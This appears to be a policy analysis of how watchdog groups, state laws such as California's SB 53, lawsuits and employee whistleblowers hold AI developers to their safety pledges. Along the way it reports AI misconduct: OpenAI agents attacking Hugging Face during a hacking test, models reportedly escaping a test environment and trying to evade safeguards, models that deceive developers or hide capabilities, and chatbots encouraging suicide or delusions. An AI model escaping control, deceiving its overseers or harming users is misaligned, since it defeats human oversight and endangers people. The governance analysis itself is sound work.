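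A company could also raise its score without changing its practices, because SaferAI tells each company what to add to its framework on every criterion and the company could paste in the suggestions. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which then came third in SaferAI's ranking. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and a framework written with expert help may be better, but lawmakers should probably give that result less weight. Stelling and colleagues accept that scoring may encourage promises made for show, and they propose independent auditing and enforcement. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company takes some risk if it adds a promise only to raise its score.

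Vague promises cause a different problem because they are so hard to break. Wang and colleagues scored these generously, awarding a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. SaferAI instead marks companies down for phrases like "may consider". This is the better way to treat vagueness, but it doesn't show whether a company kept its word. Checking that requires the promise to be precise from the start. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments insist on precise promises and ask for a public progress report after six months.

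### When the promise changes

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

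Anthropic's defence is partly that the policy was never fixed. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, adds that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The other part of the defence is that if one careful company stops while its competitors carry on, it falls behind and the danger remains.

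thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both accounts can be true. The escape clause was there, but the post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself, and Anthropic benefited from that impression for more than two years. The argument about competitors is harder to dismiss, but its weakness is that if every company makes its caution depend on the others, none of them has to go first. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned of a race to the bottom for this reason, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

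The change barely shows in the scores. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse it. But Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B-, and its overall grade stayed at C+. This is defensible because the panel graded the whole new framework, which includes outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. But a lawmaker who looked only at the grade would not know that the company had withdrawn its best-known promise.

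A score for compliance might also have missed Anthropic's change. The Seoul commitments, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), let companies change their approach if they explain why in public, and Anthropic did so. To catch such changes, a scorer needs to keep the old text and compare it with each new version, which takes sustained effort. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, its fifth version in under five months, while the SaferAI scores from December 2025 are for version 2.2.

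### Use by officials

At least one official body has cited these scorecards. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, refers to the Seoul tracker in its account of what companies did after the summit. That is a modest use, since ITU doesn't regulate AI developers. Scorers have also addressed lawmakers directly. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2023 another group of researchers scored developers against the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act and used the results to recommend changes while legislators were still negotiating it.

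The best evidence on whether such rankings are useful comes from an older one by Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. A 2024 study of the 2018 edition, based on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that the ranking gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that they could adapt to their own purposes. If AI scorecards work the same way, they may reach lawmakers mostly through other groups, which will choose the grades that suit their case.

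## What happens when a group says a company broke a safety promise?

Accusing a company of breaking a particular promise is more serious than giving it a low grade, but until recently the worst the company could suffer was embarrassment. In January 2026, California's SB 53 made it illegal for the largest developers to break their own safety frameworks. Within six weeks, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing so, which was the first public test of the law.

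### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write and publish a safety framework, then "implement" and "comply with" it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does then, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

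With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

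Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach might cost more than that.

The legislature let companies define the danger levels and choose the safeguards, then made their choices binding, so a company's voluntary pledge can now work as a legal rule. The company can still change the rule, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But while a promise stands, the attorney general only has to prove that the company made it and didn't keep it, not that anyone was hurt or that the safeguard was a good idea. If the promise and the evidence of the breach are both public, a group with no inside access can find the violation first.

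### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code with little supervision. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious. It said the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out, and would apply the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

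The argument is about which safeguards those were. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table listing the risk that each dangerous capability creates and the safeguards OpenAI requires. For High cyber capability, the required safeguards are security controls, protection against misuse and, "for large-scale internal deployment", protection against misalignment. Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving OpenAI's staff, sabotaging their research or hiding what it can do.

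On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that they weren't necessary. It pointed to the words "in conjunction with" in the risk column of its framework, which describes the danger of a model that can both get around technical controls and act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this long-range autonomy.

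| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The Midas Project and Encode |
|---|---|---|
| When the framework calls for misalignment safeguards | When High cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy | When cyber capability is High |
| Whether the wording is clear | It is ambiguous, and future versions will be more explicit | Encode: it doesn't look ambiguous. Midas: if it was, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release |
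| Whether the model has long-range autonomy | No, judging by indirect tests and its own experts | Midas: OpenAI can't prove that it doesn't |
| Whether OpenAI broke SB 53 | No, it is "confident in our compliance" | Midas: it appears so |

The critics' reading of the wording is more convincing. The risk column explains why OpenAI is worried, and the safeguards column lists what OpenAI will do in response. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", so it could have put long-range autonomy there too.

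OpenAI's best argument is about the purpose of misalignment safeguards, which would obviously address only one danger in that part of the table, the one involving long-range autonomy. A second table in the framework also helps OpenAI a little, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model with long-range autonomy is rated High in any category. That entry would add little for cyber-capable models if their High rating already triggered the safeguards. A court could reasonably find the framework ambiguous but might not excuse OpenAI, which wrote it.

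OpenAI's evidence on autonomy is weaker. The company conceded in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on other tests as proxies. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The test results in the card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of simulated hacking scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. However, it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company.

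OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading.

There is much less dispute about whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards. It wrote in the card that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. The Midas Project therefore didn't need a leak to make its case, because OpenAI's own documents contained both the promise and the best evidence that OpenAI hadn't kept it.

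SB 53's good-faith exception might not protect OpenAI, because it covers a company's statements but not its conduct. Even if OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed that it was complying, it could still have violated the law if a court preferred the critics' reading. OpenAI published its note about the ambiguity when it released the model, so it evidently knew about the stricter reading by then. It could have amended the framework first. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, made this point, and Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

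Neither group is neutral. A California State Assembly analysis lists Encode as one of SB 53's three sponsors, and OpenAI had subpoenaed The Midas Project in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But this matters less than it would if the claim relied on private information, because anyone can read the two documents and decide who is right.

Within hours, Fortune rewrote its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher in the story. It also clarified that OpenAI had meant its note in the system card to resolve wording the company considered ambiguous. The allegation stayed the same, but a legislative aide who read only the headline would have got a different impression in the evening than in the morning.

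### What the attorney general did

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't comment on investigations, including whether one existed. The office was still building its own expertise through a new AI oversight programme, which Bonta described to Reuters that month, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

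No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is known to have followed. The office may have found OpenAI's reading plausible, had more urgent cases, or been investigating in private, but an outside group has no way to tell which.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the same two groups cited the framework again. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity. This charge was more serious than the one in February because OpenAI promises in the framework to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin also asked OpenAI whether it disputed the designation.

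This time the state acted publicly, although on a broader question. By the end of September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI about this and other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over information and is not a finding that it broke the law. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

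California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on its agents.

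These legal grounds are much older than SB 53, which may not fit the attack well. A critical safety incident under the law usually involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. The law also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's agents were in a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could dispute whether it was that kind of test. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

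There's no public evidence that The Midas Project's complaint led to the lawsuit. METR's investigation and OpenAI's admissions were probably much more useful to the state. The attack doesn't prove the February complaint right either, since Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* attributes it to GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased models, not GPT-5.3-Codex. But the attack did show that safeguards against a model misbehaving during internal use, which had looked like a technicality in February, were worth arguing about.

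### Gemini 2.5 Pro

A British campaign made a similar complaint against Google the year before, but there was no law to enforce. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in March 2025 without publishing a safety report. It described the release as experimental and published a first, short report about three weeks later.

On 29 August 2025, the British branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter signed by 60 members of the Commons and the Lords. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to be open about how it assesses its models' risks and how outsiders are involved. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set a timetable for publishing its safety reports. Google answered that it was fulfilling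 its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company could interpret a key phrase to its own advantage. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for a model's safety report, so Google could publish one weeks after release and still claim to have kept its word. The parliamentarians had a good argument that a safety report is most useful before people start using the model. But they could only ask, because nobody had the job of deciding whether Google had kept its commitments.

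California's law would have settled most of this. It requires a developer to publish its report no later than when it deploys a model, which means making the model available for others to use. According to AGORA, the law exempts access mainly for development or evaluation. Google might have argued that an experimental release qualified, but that would have been difficult to argue for a model it was offering to the general public. If the model was large enough for the law to cover it, the same delay today would probably be a violation.

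Unlike the American complaint, the British letter had the public support of 60 legislators. PauseAI had turned a detail of Google's publishing schedule into a complaint that members of several parties signed. Such support helps a group that wants a new law more than one that wants a company to obey an existing law, because an attorney general deciding whether to sue needs evidence of a breach, which signatures don't provide.

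### Safety statements as evidence in court

Companies can also be sued over their safety statements under ordinary consumer and product law. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive and unfair trade practices and a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and its founding promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made children dependent on it.

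The complaint also shows why public statements are useful to outsiders. Florida makes its allegations "upon personal knowledge as to all public statements" by OpenAI and Altman, but only "upon information and belief" about everything else. The state can use a web page to prove what OpenAI told the public, but it will probably need internal documents to prove what OpenAI knew at the time.

Some quotations help the state's case more than others. Courts often dismiss broad, boastful claims as sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on, and they may well treat a mission statement the same way. A specific assurance to parents is more promising for the state, because a parent might rely on it when deciding whether to let a child use the product. Florida also needs good evidence that the assurance was false. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, for instance, it cites a study that found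 errors in around 45% of answers about the news, but that figure combines results from several companies' chatbots.

Tech Justice Law, a non-profit, uses similar material on behalf of people who say technology products have harmed them. Its *Complaint* for Michael Lines, a Californian man, alleges that the GPT-4o model encouraged his religious delusions before he attempted suicide in 2025. His lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". They also quote a warning from OpenAI's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman's reply that the company had more to do and was committed to doing it. They use the first quotation to argue that the product was defective, and the exchange to argue that Altman knew about safety problems and had promised to fix them.

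The admission is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI made it in late April 2025 about an update it had released only days before and then withdrawn, whereas Lines's crisis, according to the complaint, came in March. Earlier versions may have had the same fault, but his lawyers will have to show that with other evidence, such as his conversations with the model.

These are all allegations. OpenAI has contested similar claims in an earlier case over the death of a teenager in California, which Tech Justice Law helped to bring. It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, argued that he had misused the product, and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

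Lawsuits like these may discourage companies from being candid. If a company's admissions end up in a complaint, its lawyers will want it to publish less. OpenAI's admission that its internal monitoring was inadequate was one of the most informative sentences in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, and also one of the most useful to the company's critics. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring a minimum of disclosure, but a company can comply with much less detail than OpenAI gave. California's suit against OpenAI could worsen the problem, since it also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

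### What a small group can and can't do

The Midas Project showed that a small group can find a possible violation, explain it clearly enough for a journalist to report it, and get a company to publicly defend its reading of its own rules, all within five days of a model's release. Such a group can also send its findings to the attorney general, whose office may not have anyone comparing each new system card with the company's safety framework. These checks are worth doing even if no fine follows, because a company that expects them has a reason to fix its wording before the next release.

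A group can't make a company hand over test results or internal messages, a serious limitation when a case depends on something like GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. It also can't impose a penalty, or sue under SB 53 if the attorney general does nothing. It can do more when it represents someone with their own claim, as Tech Justice Law does, because the parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from each other. But that requires a client who has already been harmed, and SB 53 is meant to prevent harm.

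The law also lets the public report critical safety incidents directly to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a group that suspects a company of hiding an incident can't look up whether the company reported it. The office must produce yearly summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymous.

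## What do groups do with warnings from company employees?

Some employees may know what their company has chosen to hide from outsiders, because they work with models before release, read internal messages and hear what managers say in private. Employees who warn the public also risk their salary, shares and future jobs in a small industry, which makes their warnings more credible than the company's own.

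An employee's warning is one person's view, and the employees who speak out are not a random sample. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers and that one in 1,000 would resign with a public warning even if the danger were slight. The chance of at least one such resignation would be over 99%, so a lawmaker would learn very little from a resignation alone. What the person saw and whether colleagues confirm it matter much more.

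### What help an employee needs

Groups usually start with legal advice, because most employees have signed confidentiality agreements and can't easily tell what they may reveal, or to whom. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit for people inside AI companies, lists lawyers who will advise them for free and publishes accounts of what happened to earlier whistleblowers. Whistleblower Aid, another non-profit, represented Frances Haugen when she took Facebook's internal research to Congress in 2021.

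Some employees also need a way to avoid coming forward alone. Psst, a non-profit for technology workers, lets them deposit information in an encrypted online safe. Its lawyers can then look for other people with the same concern.

After that, an employee may need an official who will listen, a journalist, or someone to handle interview requests. Money is the hardest thing to provide, because a senior researcher may stand to lose more in company shares than any support group could replace.

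### The Right to Warn letter

In early 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left that spring. He put about $2 million at risk, which was 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

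In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and a suitable independent body, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

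The signatories did not describe a particular dangerous model, so outsiders had little to check. But the signatories gave legislators a list of protections to write into law, and two measures now cover much of that list.

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report to regulators or Congress and bar companies from making them sign away that protection. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August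 2026.

It isn't clear how much of this legislation is due to the letter. Even the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which has an interest in showing that speaking out works, says the direct effect of Kokotajlo's case on policy is unknown, though both American measures address problems he helped to expose.

The American measures also leave gaps. SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may not qualify. Neither measure protects people who go to the press, although that protection was the letter's most contentious request.

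### "Pacing the Frontier"

The next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was much larger. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed it in July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The request was fairly modest, since a government could build the means to slow AI down without using them.

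Because so many people signed it, the letter is better evidence of opinion inside the companies than any single resignation, and it is harder to dismiss. Companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or "merely a disgruntled employee", as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* puts it, but that description would be implausible for a company's own founders.

But the founders' signatures make the letter less independent. Signing is much safer for a junior researcher when senior managers have signed too, and some people may sign because their colleagues have. The letter is therefore somewhere between a warning from employees and one from a company. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive titled his own essay with nearly the same phrase.

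### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

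The post had over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg.

Coxon's warning was a forecast and a report of what his colleagues believed, rather than an accusation that Anthropic had broken a promise. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he called Anthropic's safety efforts sincere in a Wall Street Journal interview. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

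Some of those colleagues backed him up. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, echoed Coxon's account. These statements are good evidence of what Anthropic's safety researchers think, because all three men still work there and had little to gain by agreeing with Coxon. They are weaker evidence that the risk is above 10%, since nobody can reliably calculate it.

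Coxon also gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving after four months, two months before any of them would have vested. Axios reported that he still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI too, so it is hard to see how the warning would have made him richer.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Seven months earlier, it had dropped the policy's best-known pledge to pause.

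Advocacy groups also took up the warning. In a Public Citizen statement, J.B. Branch, who directs the group's federal work on AI, pointed out that Coxon was not the first researcher to leave the industry over safety. This is useful context for legislators who might otherwise treat him as a lone eccentric.

### What lawmakers asked for

Members of Congress responded more widely to the Anthropic researchers' safety warnings than to earlier warnings from employees. According to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Democrats led the calls for new rules, but a smaller number of Republicans joined them, including some lawmakers who seldom push hard on AI.

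| Lawmaker | Response in the week of the resignation |
|---|---|
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Called the risk "scary as hell" and pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks |
| Anna Paulina Luna, Republican representative | Asked the House speaker for a special session on AI |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Wrote to OpenAI for details of the attack on Hugging Face |
| Richard Blumenthal, Democratic senator | Wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI's agents had tried more widely to evade safeguards |
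| Amy Klobuchar, Democratic senator | Said the Senate bill she was negotiating should make companies work with government experts to test models |
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | Was working on legislation to pause AI development |

Most of this was milder than what Coxon wanted. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he was hopeful that US labs could agree on a pace, but thought that preventing a global race might require a step as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Only Sanders proposed anything close to that. The others mostly asked for testing, information or time in the legislature, which were already on the agenda.

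Some of these steps might have happened without Coxon. Hawley and Blumenthal were asking what OpenAI's agents had done, and several other lawmakers had sent OpenAI similar letters in the preceding weeks. OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules the day after Coxon's post. Lawmakers already had a concrete incident to worry about in the Hugging Face attack when Coxon's post gave them an occasion to speak.

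Lichtenberg attributes much of the post's reach to timing. By September, polls showed that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, so a warning about AI companies found a receptive audience. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. On either account, the number of views reflects the public's mood and is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

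### Who helped Coxon?

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon began giving interviews on the day he posted. A Wall Street Journal exclusive appeared alongside the post, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, so he had evidently done some planning. Coxon answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

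On 24 September, Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been booking Coxon's interviews. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for 9 September. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions.

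Pirate Wires went further in its own summary, which SmokingJoe (2026) reposted on the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. It said that, according to a source with direct knowledge, DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The summary isn't neutral, since it calls the public reaction a "panic stirred up by Jacob".

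Coxon's fullest known answer is narrower than the one he gave Baier. He told the Washington Post that no organisation had helped him before he posted, and mentioned a group chat of about ten people, according to *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState.

The booking email is compatible with that answer, because DEY. could have started work once the post was public. The claim about Soares is harder to reconcile with the answer, since it suggests that the firm knew the date beforehand. But that claim rests on one anonymous source, and somebody in the group chat could have passed on the date. The bigger problem is "Not at all", which was wrong if the firm was already booking his interviews when Baier asked.

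This does little to weaken most of what Coxon said about AI. His argument that competition leads companies to cut corners is as good or bad as before, and anyone can assess it without trusting him. Asianet Newsable notes that Pirate Wires didn't challenge his claims about risk. His colleagues had also confirmed the most striking of these, about what AI researchers believe.

Other claims depend more on his word. He wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound reasonable in the press but express their fears in private. Lawmakers who can't hear those conversations have to decide whether to believe him, and a misleading answer on another subject is a fair reason for more caution. The account of how the campaign began loses the most credibility. If lawmakers thought one man had arranged the wave of interviews without help, they should now see it as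 at least partly the work of professionals.

The Obsolete newsletter argues that the response wasn't manufactured, because if an astroturf campaign (paid activity disguised as a grassroots movement) could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. That is a good answer to the claim that a PR firm created the public reaction, but it doesn't address the claim that one arranged Coxon's interviews.

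Getting professional help is not suspicious in itself. Haugen had a public relations firm as well as lawyers, and the companies Coxon criticised have press departments. DEY.'s clients also disagree about AI. They have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to cause extinction, and Timnit Gebru, who thinks such talk distracts from present harms.

It matters who chose to promote Coxon and who paid for it. He isn't publicly listed as a client of DEY., so somebody else may have paid, or nobody may have. If an advocacy group did, it helped decide which of several thousand employees Congress would hear from, and lawmakers should take that into account. Disclosing this at the start would probably have done Coxon little harm.

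### When journalists are the channel

In November, employees reached lawmakers without anyone resigning or going on television. On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models couldn't be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) says that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates had spoken to Axios. Some thought the problem of controlling such models was technical and fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

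By the next day, four senators had called for action. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now". Brian Schatz said that because "the alarm is nearly universal", it was indefensible to leave the matter until next year. Chris Van Hollen said Congress must act, and Sanders again called for a pause. Three are Democrats and Sanders votes with them, so the response was narrower than in September, although Mills was writing specifically about Democrats.

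Unlike Coxon, the employees who spoke to Axios kept their jobs and their anonymity. The reporters could compare two dozen accounts instead of relying on one. They could also report disagreement between employees, which someone promoting a single whistleblower has little reason to mention. But readers can't tell who the sources were or what they wanted, so they have to trust that Axios checked.

Schatz's phrase "nearly universal" also omits the disagreement among the two dozen people, some of whom thought the problem could be fixed. So few people can't show that alarm is nearly universal at companies with thousands of employees. The senators didn't need the reporters to suggest a remedy either, since Kelly's independent examiners closely resemble what Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for in September.

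## How did groups help turn safety pledges into state laws?

The largest AI developers had already promised to do most of what California's SB 53 requires, such as publishing a safety framework. In a press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments". Turning them into law took two bills, a veto and about a year and a half. Three non-profits sponsored each bill.

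### What a sponsor does

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, according to the California Senate's analysis of the bill, which lists them under the heading "source". In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that asks for the bill and works to get it passed. The legislator who introduces the bill, who would be called its sponsor in Congress, is its "author".

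A sponsor typically brings an idea, and often a draft, to a legislator who might introduce it. It then explains the subject to the legislator's staff, suggests new wording when others object, collects letters of support and finds witnesses. Only legislators can introduce or amend a bill, so a sponsor that dislikes an amendment can argue against it or withdraw its support, but can't block it.

Much of this work on SB 53 was public. According to a hearing transcript from CalMatters, Wiener presented the bill alongside Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action. When Wiener announced major amendments in July 2025, Encode (2025) praised them in a press release the same day, so it evidently knew about them in advance. A month later, Encode (2025) sent a coalition's letter of support to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, which examines what bills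 will cost.

By September, the California State Assembly listed more than 50 supporters of the bill, although it counted Encode three times under slightly different names. The supporters included unions, parents' groups, Common Sense Media and The Midas Project, which five months later accused OpenAI of breaking the new law.

The sponsors had different priorities. Encode and the Secure AI Project work on AI risk, while Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) began with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. CalCompute has little to do with safety frameworks, but it probably helped win over supporters such as the University of California, which may host it.

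It is harder to find out who wrote which words. In a speaker's biography, the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, calls Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, "a central figure behind" SB 53, though such biographies tend to be favourable. According to the biography, he had also worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the earlier bill, so he probably brought useful experience of how that bill failed.

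### SB 1047, the bill that failed

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond the companies' pledges. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode, then called Encode Justice. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the April version would have required a developer to certify under penalty of perjury, before training a very large model, that it could reasonably rule out certain hazardous capabilities. These included helping to make a weapon that could cause mass casualties and enabling cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

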